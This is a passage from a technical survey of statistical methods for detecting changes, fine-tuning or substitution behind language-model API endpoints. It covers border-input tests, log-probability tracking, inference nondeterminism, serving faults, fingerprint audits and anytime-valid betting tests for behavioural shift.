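Chauvin and colleagues used 50 reference samples and 3 later ones. For two tied tokens, the first term, which is the chance that all the reference samples are the same token, is 2/2^50, or about 2 × 10^−15, so the reference samples almost certainly include both tokens. The second term, which is the same chance for the later samples, is 2/2³ = 0.25.

The tester misses a change only if every token they see is one that both models can produce. The probability of this is at most *s*₁^*n*₁ × *s*₂^*n*₂, where *s*₁ is the share of the base model's tied tokens that the tested model also produces, and *s*₂ is the share of the tested model's tokens that the base model also produces. Usually, a change breaks the tie and leaves only one of the two tokens. Then *s*₁ is ½ and *s*₂ is 1, so with *n*₁ = 50 the probability of missing the change is at most (½)^50,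 or about 10^−15.

The test on a single prompt misses almost no broken ties, but its 25% false alarm rate makes it useless on its own. Six later samples would lower this rate to about 3%. Adding prompts while still raising an alarm for any mismatch increases the rate. With five prompts, it is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%.

In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead calculated the total variation distance between the reference and later samples for each prompt, and averaged it over five prompts. Suppose each prompt's reference samples split evenly between two answers. If the three later samples are all the same, the distance is 0.5. If they split two to one, it is 1/6. If the model has not changed, the average reaches 0.5 only when all five prompts give three identical answers, which has a probability of (¼)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. If a change breaks all five ties, so that each prompt always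 gets the same answer, the average is always 0.5.

The threshold still involves a trade-off between missed changes and false alarms. If a change only moves each prompt from 50/50 to 90/10, each prompt gives three identical answers 73% of the time, and all five do so only 21% of the time. Requiring only four of the five would detect this change 59% of the time, but the false alarm rate would be 1.6%. Several prompts also work better than one for the same number of requests, as ten samples from each of five prompts outperformed 50 samples from a single prompt.

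Hourly monitoring of an endpoint takes 8,760 checks a year, so even a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 produces eight or nine false alarms a year. Requiring two alarms in a row reduces this to about one in 120 years but delays detection by an hour. This calculation assumes that errors in successive checks are independent, which may not be true, since every check uses the same 50 reference samples and a busy server may behave unusually for hours.

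### Tracking log-probabilities

A tester who can see log-probabilities does not need to look for border inputs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, an earlier paper by Chauvin and three of the same colleagues, describes a test that sends the letter "x" and requests one token of output. The endpoint returns that token and the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens.

These numbers vary slightly even when the model stays the same. Over two weeks, GPT-4.1's log-probabilities for the prompt "x" fluctuated around a stable average. The tester therefore repeats the request and calculates each token's average log-probability in the first sample (*a*ᵢ) and in the second (*b*ᵢ). The test statistic is the average absolute difference over all *n* tokens that appear in either sample:

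*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

If a token is missing from one reply's list, the tester fills in the lowest log-probability on that list, since the missing value cannot be higher. A permutation test then gives a p-value.

Suppose the average log-probability of "Hello" moves from −0.50 to −0.56, and that of "Hi" from −1.20 to −1.10. Then *S* = (0.06 + 0.10)/2 = 0.08. The probability of "Hello" has fallen from about 61% to 57%. A tester who sees only text would need about 3,000 answers from each model to detect this change. Log-probabilities give a direct measurement in every reply, so ten replies from each model may be enough if the server's fluctuations are small.

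The choice of prompt hardly matters here. Across 16 prompts, the longest (33 tokens) performed only about one percentage point better than the shortest. Fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights, so it shifts the log-probabilities slightly after almost any text. Most prompts hide these shifts from a black-box tester, which is why border inputs help.

### The TinyChange benchmark

The same group built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change each method can detect. It consists of altered versions of open models, ranging from barely changed to ruined. Some versions come from ordinary fine-tuning or LoRA, with one to several hundred training steps, each on a single example. Others have random noise added to their weights, or a fraction of their weights set to zero. For the fine-tuning, the researchers chose real conversations between users and GPT-4 because these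 resemble what the models already write, which makes the change hard to detect.

The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the test statistic is higher for a randomly chosen comparison of two different models than for one of a model with itself. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The group first ran the benchmark with 290 altered versions of five models to evaluate log-probability tracking. They then ran it with nine models and some even smaller changes to evaluate B3IT. The costs are for a year of hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices.

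| Method | Access | Benchmark run | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | First | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | Black-box | First | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Black-box | First | 0.67 | $146 |
| B3IT | Black-box | Second | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Model equality testing at temperature 0 | Black-box | Second | 0.88 | $67 |

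At the same $2.20 cost as B3IT, model equality testing reached an AUC of only 0.61 in the second run. B3IT still had an AUC of 0.87 after a single step of fine-tuning. Log-probability tracking can also detect a single step, according to the first paper. In this benchmark, one step means training on one conversation with a learning rate of 0.000001.

The $0.14 for log-probability tracking is too low for a fair comparison with B3IT's $2.20, because it covers only one request per hour, while each test in the benchmark used ten replies from each model. At that rate, a monitor would take ten hours after a change to collect enough replies. The $2.20 covers a complete check of 15 requests every hour. Ten log-probability requests per hour would cost about $1.40, so the two methods cost roughly the same for the same speed.

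LoRA was much harder to detect than ordinary fine-tuning in the first run. For the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. This is partly because LoRA can change the weights only in a limited number of directions. The learning rate probably also matters. TinyChange uses the same very low rate for both methods. Zhu and colleagues, whose rank-based test detected LoRA early in training, used a rate 100 times higher. LoRA may be easier to detect at that higher rate than these results suggest.

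An AUC also does not show how a method performs at the very low false alarm rates that hourly monitoring requires. A method can have an AUC of 0.87 and still miss most single-step changes once the tester sets the threshold high enough to avoid a false alarm every week.

### What the methods found on commercial endpoints

The group used log-probability tracking to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each endpoint's latest 24 replies with the previous 24. They flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint, a far stricter standard than the benchmark's. An *S* of 1.0 means a typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the study would have missed most light fine-tuning.

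It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be especially stable. Two were on free endpoints whose paid versions showed the same change, so the number of separate events is probably slightly lower. In at least one case, only the text of the tokens changed and the probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a tokenizer update. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes.

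No provider confirmed any of the suspected changes. When the researchers asked some of them about earlier detections, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI would not share details. Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

For B3IT, Chauvin and colleagues searched 93 endpoints for border inputs and monitored the 53 where they found at least one. They sampled each border input three times a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. This rule, too, favours large changes. For example, if a prompt's reference samples split 60/40 between two tokens and the model later returns only the more common one, the distance is just 0.4.

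Eight endpoints counted as changed under this rule, and a public announcement confirms one of the changes. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI announced that it was redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Two of the other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected requests for that model to a newer version on January 23, and the researchers suggest that the other two providers may have done the same.

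The only confirmed change is therefore a swap between two models of different sizes, which much cruder tests could also have caught. The evidence that B3IT detects slight fine-tuning comes from the benchmark, where the researchers controlled both the model and the server.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, object that border inputs may stop working after a change, so the tester has to search for new ones. Their system sends the same prompts to every endpoint and compares the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. Each check takes 800 short requests. In a controlled trial, the system detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and compressed weights at the next check, but it took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The trial did not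 include fine-tuning.

This objection matters little for a single comparison between a base model and its fine-tuned version, because the tester needs only one set of border inputs. Even for continuous monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues spent less than half a cent per endpoint on the initial search and reference samples.

In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' system also flagged a change in a model that Parasail was serving. Nobody had fine-tuned the model, but Parasail confirmed the change and explained that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed.

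### Models that do not accept a low temperature

B3IT only works if the tester can set the temperature and see the first token, which many of the strongest models no longer allow. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 return an error for requests that set a non-default temperature. Anthropic tells users to leave the setting out for Claude Fable 5.2, where reasoning is always on. Some restrictions also affect log-probability tracking. OpenAI's guidance for GPT-5.2, which a user quotes in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 not working with reusable prompts in responses api*, allows a temperature setting and log-probabilities only when reasoning is off.

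A tester can still use tied tokens at temperature 1, but then needs about 25,000 samples per model to detect the logit shift of 0.05 in the earlier example. Larger changes need fewer samples. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask models to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. As in fingerprinting, different models prefer different options, so the tester doesn't need to search specially for prompts. The tester compares the answers to each question separately, then combines the p-values with a method that gives the most weight to the smallest, since a change may show up on only one or two questions.

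This test used five questions and 250 requests in total, and detected most substitutions among 16 models. It cost less than five cents per comparison on the four models for which Miao and colleagues estimated costs. Replacing one model with another is a much larger change than light fine-tuning. Miao and colleagues also found that, for some models, minor changes in configuration caused the test to report a difference when the model was the same.

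### Whether anyone would notice

The main objection to these methods is that they show only that something changed, not whether users would notice. Border inputs make this problem worse because the tester picks them for their instability. The shift that moves a tied pair from 50/50 to 99/1 at temperature 0.01 changes an ordinary answer's probability by about half a percentage point at temperature 1. One training step on a single conversation triggers the test fairly reliably, but few people would say it changed the model's behaviour.

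The B3IT score is also a poor measure of the size of a change. Once a tie breaks, the same token appears every time, whether its logit rose by 0.05 or by 5, so a trivial adjustment can produce the same score as a complete replacement. The log-probability statistic grows with the size of the shift, but it only measures the first token after the letter "x". A provider could make long answers shorter without affecting that token, and the test would miss a change that users notice immediately.

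The researchers accept much of this. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* presents the method as a cheap alarm that should prompt a closer investigation, and states that it cannot distinguish an infrastructure change from a new model. Chauvin considers small changes acceptable as long as providers disclose them, so that users can check whether their applications still work. A reliable alarm is enough to test whether a base model and its fine-tuned version are exactly equivalent, provided that nothing else differed between the two. Finding out whether a difference matters requires measuring it on the prompts people actually send.

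## Changes in serving that look like changes in the model

A test that can detect a single step of fine-tuning can also detect changes unrelated to the weights. An endpoint's answers depend on the model and on the provider's hardware, software, settings and hidden instructions. If any of these serving conditions differ between the base and fine-tuned samples, a two-sample test may report a difference that fine-tuning did not cause.

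### Rounding and server load

Even at temperature 0, the same model on the same server can give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's September 2025 analysis, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traces this to rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. In one demonstration, adding the same eight numbers in random orders produced 102 different totals.

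According to Thinking Machines Lab, the calculations that produce a language model's answers normally don't depend on which core of a graphics processor (GPU) finishes first. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time. The lab therefore rejects the common explanation that answers vary because the cores finish in an unpredictable order.

The main cause is variation in batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. Each request requires many long sums. A large batch has enough sums to keep every core busy with whole ones. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum across several cores and then add the partial results. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so a customer's logits can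 shift slightly with other customers' traffic. If the two most likely tokens are almost tied, this shift can change which one ranks first, and every later token depends on that choice.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". Pairs of these long answers would match exactly less than 8% of the time, even though the model never changed, so short answers are much safer to compare.

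The proposed fix is software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, it divides a sum of 1,000 terms into pieces of a fixed size (three of 256 and one of 232) instead of a number of pieces that depends on the load. This software made all 1,000 answers identical, but it was slower. A smaller model took 42 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with it, compared with 26 seconds with the standard software. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, have since adopted the approach, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

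The fix works only if the hardware stays the same. In *EigenAI* (2026), 10,000 runs on two servers with the same type of GPU matched exactly, but the logits differed by about 0.0000001 between two GPU types. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes a method that gives identical results across GPU types by restricting which arithmetic operations the software uses.

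Lower numerical precision makes rounding errors larger. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With the 16-bit format BF16, accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. Using 32 bits per number made the results much more consistent.

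These errors matter less when the tester samples at temperature 1. In BF16, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If rounding pushes one of two tied logits up by one step, the odds move only from 50/50 to about 53/47. Border inputs at temperature 0 are more vulnerable. If a provider switched to software whose results don't depend on batch size, a border input whose output varied only because of rounding noise would start returning the same token every time. The tester would see a broken tie even though the weights hadn't changed.

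### Hidden instructions and faulty servers

Larger shifts come from text the provider adds to the prompt. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates changed the chatbot Grok's system prompt (the hidden instructions that precede a conversation). A provider can also connect a model to a search engine or other tools, which changes its answers without changing its weights.

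Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chips. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the serving infrastructure that made the models' answers worse in August and early September 2025.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long prompts. It began on August 5 and at first affected 0.8% of requests. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, this share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. On Amazon's cloud service, the fault never affected more than 0.18% of requests for the same model.

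The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in answers to English questions.

The third fault arose from an earlier problem. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature 0. Some steps of the calculation used 16 bits and others 32, so they could rank different tokens as the most likely. Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 because its engineers believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

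Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Each fault also had different symptoms on different platforms.

Routing faults also make a test's statistics unreliable. If requests were independent, about two of a tester's 250 would reach the wrong server at a misrouting rate of 0.8%, and about 40 at 16%. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. If all of a tester's requests go to one server, either none of the answers are affected or nearly all of them are. Two tests an hour apart could then give opposite results, each with a convincing p-value.

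### Comparing the base model with itself

A tester can account for ordinary variation in serving with self-comparisons, in which both samples come from the base model, as in Gao and colleagues' main results. The tester has to collect these samples under the conditions planned for the real comparison, which then has a p-value of:

*p* = (1 + number of self-comparisons with a statistic at least as large) / (1 + number of self-comparisons)

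With 19 self-comparisons, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. Reaching 0.01 takes 99.

Comparing a model with itself shows the normal variation only if the self-comparisons cover the same conditions as the real comparison. If the tester collects the base model's answers in January and the fine-tuned model's in March, self-comparisons within a single afternoon will understate that variation. Alternating requests between the two models is better, because a busy hour or a faulty update is then likely to affect both samples. The provider may still run the two models on different hardware.

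Comparing endpoints from different providers requires a much higher threshold. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B, using greedy decoding. The services' answers never matched the local ones exactly. Log-probabilities also varied between GPU types and between software packages, even in a controlled setting.

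### Replaying answers with the same random seed

If the tester has the model's weights, they can remove most of the randomness from the comparison instead of averaging over it. Software that samples tokens gets its random numbers from a generator, and a starting value called the seed determines the whole sequence. *DiFR* describes Token-DiFR, a method in which the provider and the tester use the same seed.

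Many serving programs sample by drawing a random number *g*ᵢ for each token *i* from a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution), adding *T* × *g*ᵢ to the token's logit *z*ᵢ and picking the token with the highest total. This selects each token with the correct probability. The tester runs the provider's answer through a reference copy of the model and scores each token *c* in it:

score = maxᵢ (*z*ᵢ + *T* *g*ᵢ) − (*z*_*c* + *T* *g*_*c*)

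Suppose the temperature is 1, "heads" has a logit of 2.0 and a random number of 0.3, and "tails" has a logit of 1.8 and a random number of 0.9. The totals are 2.3 and 2.7, so the provider should return "tails", which scores 0. If the provider returns "heads", the score is 0.4. The tester caps very large scores and averages all the scores over many tokens.

When the provider used the right model and settings, more than 98% of tokens matched. Token-DiFR distinguished 4-bit weights from the original with an AUC above 0.999 after 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect 8-bit storage of the model's intermediate results. The experiments did not include fine-tuned models.

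The tester sets the alarm threshold using configurations they consider acceptable, such as different GPUs, and including more of them can weaken the test. For Llama 3.1 8B, this made almost no difference. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score revealed a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 after a few thousand tokens when the hardware matched, but not even after 10,000 tokens when two GPU types were accepted. Switching between two software packages also made about as much difference for this model as 8-bit storage did. *DiFR* lets the user decide whether such a difference is acceptable.

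The method needs no seed at temperature 0. In November 2025, the researchers used it to check five providers of Llama 3.1 8B. Two had scores consistent with their advertised precision, and the other three differed more from the reference. Two of these, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference.

A tester who has the weights of both the base model and the fine-tuned model can check each endpoint against its own reference copy. If both endpoints match their copies, a difference between them is much more likely to come from fine-tuning. But a provider could serve the right model at temperature 0 and a cheaper one at other temperatures, so the tester should also check sampled answers if the provider accepts a seed.

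### Distributional fingerprint auditing

Distributional fingerprint auditing, introduced earlier as an option for models that do not accept a low temperature, needs only text. Miao and colleagues designed it to check resellers that forward requests to other companies' models. The tester compares the reseller's endpoint with a trusted one. To test fine-tuning, the tester would use the base model's endpoint as the trusted one.

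The test has five multiple-choice questions, three in English and two in Chinese. The tester collects 1,000 answers per question from the trusted endpoint and 50 per question from the suspect one, and can reuse the trusted endpoint's answers in later tests. A program sorts the answers by option and puts any answer that doesn't fit into a separate category, so a change in how well the model follows the format also affects the result.

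For each question, the tester calculates Pearson's chi-squared statistic:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The sum covers every answer category at both endpoints. The expected counts assume that the two endpoints have the same output distribution. Suppose the trusted endpoint answers "red" 600 times and "blue" 400 times, while the suspect one answers "red" 20 times and "blue" 30 times. Together they answer "red" 59% of the time, so the expected number of "red" answers from the suspect endpoint is 29.5. The statistic is 7.9, with a p-value of 0.005.

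The Cauchy combination test then merges the five p-values:

*T* = ⅕ Σ tan[π(½ − *p*ⱼ)]

*p* = ½ − arctan(*T*)/π

A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to the sum, while one of 0.005 adds about 64. If the other four questions have p-values of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the combined p-value is 0.025, so the tester still reports a difference. Weaker evidence can also add up, as when two p-values of 0.02 and three of 0.5 give a combined value just under 0.05. The simpler Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by five, would give 0.1. The Cauchy formula remains approximately valid for small p-values even when the questions' results are not independent, for example because the requests share a server.

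The formula works poorly for p-values near 1. A p-value of 0.99 contributes −32, which cancels out a p-value of 0.01 on another question. If both endpoints always give the same answer to a question, its p-value is 1 and its contribution is minus infinity, so the tester should leave such questions out.

Miao and colleagues tested all 240 pairs in which one of their 16 models was advertised and a different one answered, running 1,000 tests per pair. For most pairs, the average p-value was between 0.0001 and 0.001. The hardest substitution to detect was Hy3 answering in place of GLM-5.3, with an average of about 0.005. When the advertised model itself answered, the average was between 0.5 and 0.6.

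For four advertised models, they also reported the share of correct verdicts, which exceeded 99.5% with 50 answers per question. This figure is a poor measure of false alarms, because 15 of the 16 cases it covers are substitutions. A test that always reported a difference would score 94%, and a score above 99.5% still allows a false alarm rate of up to 8%. The benchmark did not cover light fine-tuning.

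### Unchanged models that fail the test

Miao and colleagues then changed the settings of four models without changing the models themselves. They tried 26 configurations, not all of them on every model, and ran 100 tests for each. If the settings made no difference, about 95% of the tests should have passed.

| Change in settings | Examples | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Neutral system prompt, temperature of 0.8 or 1.2, shorter maximum answer | At least 69% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but low under some settings for GPT-6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek Flash |
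| Moderate | Instruction to use lowercase or a data format | 0–1% for DeepSeek Flash, with wide variation for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GLM-5.3 |
| Large | Persona, instruction to pick the first option, temperature near 0 | 0% for GPT-6 Sol, 0–6% for GLM-5.3, and 0% under most settings but 100% under some for the other two |

A failed test is weak evidence that the model changed, unless the tester knows that the serving settings stayed the same. Self-comparison does not solve this problem because it covers variation that was present when the tester collected the samples, but not a system prompt that the provider adds later.

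### When only some requests reach another model

A provider may also use mixed routing, sending only a share *w* of requests to another model. If P is the advertised model's output distribution and Q is the substitute's, the tester samples from (1 − *w*)P + *w*Q. The total variation distance between this mixture and P is *w* times the distance between P and Q. Because the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the distance, detecting a 20% share takes roughly 25 times as many samples as detecting a full replacement.

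Cai and colleagues tried model equality testing on answers from two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, mixed with answers from 8-bit versions of the same models. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate. Even without mixing, text classifiers trained on 10,000 answers from each version did no better than chance at telling the compressed models from the originals.

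If the tester has reference samples from possible substitutes, they can estimate the share. Suppose the advertised model answers "heads" 50% of the time, the substitute does so 90% of the time, and the endpoint does so 60% of the time. The estimated share is (0.6 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 25%. With more questions and candidates, Miao and colleagues choose the substitute *s* and share *w* that make the observed answers most likely, by maximising:

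ℓ(*s*, *w*) = Σ *n*(*y*) log[(1 − *w*)P(*y*) + *w*Q_*s*(*y*)]

Here *n*(*y*) is the number of times answer *y* appeared, and the sum covers all answers to all questions. In simulations with the same 240 pairs, the typical error for an even mixture was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question and 3 points with 200. When the substitute handled every request, ten answers per question were enough to identify it 99.9% of the time.

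These simulations drew new answers from the stored reference samples, kept the share constant and always included the true substitute among the candidates. With a real endpoint, the formula returns a share even if no substitute exists. If fine-tuning had raised the probability of "heads" to 60% on every request, the calculation above would still give 25%. Repeating the calculation with several questions provides a partial check, because a real mixture should give roughly the same share for each.

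### When the operator may have changed something

A reported difference shows that two endpoints behaved differently on the tested prompts at the time of the test. To attribute it to fine-tuning, the tester needs evidence that the provider served both models the same way. The strongest black-box design alternates requests between the two models through one provider with identical settings, compares each model with itself, and repeats the test on different days. Even then, the provider might give only one model a hidden instruction, or compress only one.

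Continuing to sample the base model helps narrow down the cause of later changes. If the base and fine-tuned endpoints both shift between January and March, the most likely explanation is a change in serving. If only the fine-tuned endpoint shifts, the cause is probably specific to that endpoint, but it could be either new weights or new settings. If the provider has retired the base model and the tester has only its old answers, the tester cannot separate the effect of fine-tuning from later changes in serving unless they can run the base model themselves.

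The operator can also hide a real difference, by accident or on purpose. If a routing error sends requests for the fine-tuned model to the base model, the tester will find no difference and may wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had no effect. A dishonest operator could recognise test prompts and send only those to the model the tester expects.

The cause may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether a service still works as before. Anthropic's customers received worse answers in August 2025 whether or not the weights had changed. For cases where the cause does matter, Cai and colleagues suggest trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can certify which software and weights are running. In their trial with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced tokens per second by less than 3%. The provider has to offer the certificate, and the customer has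 to trust the chip's manufacturer. A certificate can confirm that the two endpoints run the same software with different weights, but the tester still has to measure how differently the models behave.

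## Testing whether a change is large enough to matter

Almost any fine-tuning shifts a model's output distribution at least slightly, so exact equivalence is nearly always false, and a sufficiently sensitive test will detect a difference given enough samples. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "heads" from 50% to 50.1%, a test with about 3.9 million flips per model will detect the change with 80% power, though few users would care about it. Chauvin and colleagues' border inputs can reveal such a shift with far fewer samples.

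A tolerance lets testers ignore small shifts in behaviour, but it requires a measure of difference that reflects something users care about. Testers usually score each model's answers and compare the scores.

### Behavioural shift auditing

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a test of this kind that needs only black-box access. They intend it for companies that keep fine-tuning a model and want to know about drastic side effects, and for regulators that have certified a model and want to check later versions.

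The tester first chooses a scoring function, which gives each answer a number between 0 and 1. For toxicity, Richter and colleagues use Perspective API, a service whose score estimates the share of readers who would find a text toxic. Scoring each model's answers to many prompts gives a distribution of scores for each model. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two distributions is at most the tolerance ε.

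To measure this distance, the test uses a betting function φ, a small neural network that turns a score into a number between −½ and ½. If *b* is the base model's score and *b*′ the fine-tuned model's, the distance is the largest average value of φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′) any such network can achieve. Because φ can respond to any part of the scale, the test can detect that a model gives more very toxic and more very harmless answers, even if its average toxicity has not changed.

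The tester starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. In each round, they send one prompt to both models, score the two answers and multiply the wealth by:

(1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′)) / e^ε

The numerator is above 1 if φ's bet on how the scores differ was correct. The denominator cancels out the gains from a tolerable difference. The tester then retrains φ on all the scores so far to find the function that would have made the wealth grow fastest, and uses it in the next round. The tester stops and reports a difference as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false alarm rate α of 5%. In practice, Richter and colleagues process the prompts in batches and retrain φ after each batch.

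The tester must bet on a round's scores before training φ on them, because otherwise it could profit from pure noise. *From Approachability Residuals to Anytime-Valid Evidence* (2026) describes the same order for betting tests in general, where the tester commits to a function and a stake before seeing the next pair of observations.

Suppose φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′) is 0.2 in every round. With no tolerance, the wealth grows by 20% per round and passes 20 in round 17. With a tolerance of 0.1, each round multiplies the wealth by 1.2/e^0.1, or about 1.086, so it passes 20 in round 37.

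| Tolerance | Wealth multiplied by, per round | Rounds until the test reports a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.200 | 17 |
| 0.05 | 1.141 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 1.086 | 37 |
| 0.15 | 1.033 | 93 |
| 0.19 | 0.992 | Never |

### Why the tester can stop at any time

An ordinary test is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. A tester who checks the p-value after every batch, and stops once it drops below 0.05, gets a new chance of a false alarm with each check. If they set no limit on the number of batches, a false alarm is practically certain.

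The betting test is anytime-valid, meaning the bound on its false alarm rate holds however often the tester looks and whenever they stop. If the true distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε. The expected wealth therefore never rises above its starting value of 1. Suppose the tester stops betting once the wealth reaches 20. If this happened with probability greater than 5%, the expected wealth would be more than 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is impossible. This is Ville's inequality.

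Richter and colleagues compared their betting test with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test repeated after every batch of 25 prompts, using two sets of answers from the same model. Over 24 runs per model, the repeated test raised two false alarms each for Llama-3 8B and Gemma, while the betting test raised one for Llama-3 8B and none for Gemma. Neither raised any for Mistral. These counts are too small to be strong evidence by themselves, but they are consistent with the theory.

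### Experiments on toxicity and translation

Richter and colleagues first tried the test with no tolerance. They removed the safety training of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by fine-tuning them with LoRA on 50,000 harmful answers from BeaverTails, and saved ten copies of each model during training. The test compared the toxicity of each copy with that of the original on up to 2,000 prompts, 48 times per copy. It detected even the least changed copies of Llama-3 in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts the more a copy had changed. When it compared the original models with themselves, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

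They then simulated an audit of harmless-looking fine-tuning. They trained five versions of Llama-3 8B Instruct on tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as mathematics, translation and describing code, but toxicity still rose. The most toxic of the five, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a version trained specifically to refuse fewer requests.

Richter and colleagues set the strictest tolerance at 0.0038, the distance they measured between Llama-3 and the same model with different sampling settings, including a temperature raised from 0.7 to 1.2. They set the loosest at 0.076, the distance between Llama-3 and the version trained to refuse less. With up to 4,000 prompts per run, the test detected all five versions in every run at low tolerances. It detected a version less often as the tolerance approached that version's estimated distance from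 the original.

In two cases, 3 of 24 runs for one version reported a difference even though the tolerance was as large as the estimated distance. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would produce three or more false alarms in 24 runs about 12% of the time, so this may be chance. The estimated distance may also have been too low.

The translation experiment scored outputs with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation. The tolerance was 0.0072, the distance between Llama-3 8B with a simple prompt and the same model with worked examples in the prompt. The rationale is that a developer may not mind a change no larger than the effect of rewriting the prompt. The test compared Llama-3 with Aya-23-8B, a separate multilingual model with a much higher average score (0.297 versus 0.168), and nearly always detected the difference within 100 prompts.

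With larger models, the same procedure gave a tolerance of 0.0604, more than eight times as high, because worked examples helped Llama-3 70B much more, raising its average score from 0.079 to 0.121. Aya-23-35B's average score was 0.123, 55% higher than that of Llama-3 70B with the simple prompt, but the test did not detect a difference between them in any of ten runs with up to 600 prompts.

### What it means when the test reports nothing

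If the wealth reaches 20, the tester has good evidence that the change exceeds the tolerance. If it doesn't, the change may be small, the tester may have used too few prompts, or φ may have learned too little about the difference.

Another, less obvious reason is that the test can miss differences larger than the tolerance. In the table above, it never reports a gain of 0.2 when the tolerance is 0.19, because the fee e^0.19 is slightly more than 1.2. The range of missed differences is narrow when the gain is the same in every round, but much wider when gains vary. Suppose a program scores answers only as toxic or not, and fine-tuning raises the share of toxic answers from 10% to 15% on every prompt. The distance between the models is then about 0.05. In 13.5% of rounds only the fine-tuned model's answer is toxic, in 8.5% only the base model's is, and in the rest the scores are equal. Because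 so many bets lose, φ must keep its bets small, and even the best φ makes the wealth grow by only about 0.57% per round. With no tolerance, the test needs roughly 520 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.01, a fifth of the actual distance, the fee is larger than the growth, and the test will probably never report a difference, however many prompts the tester sends.

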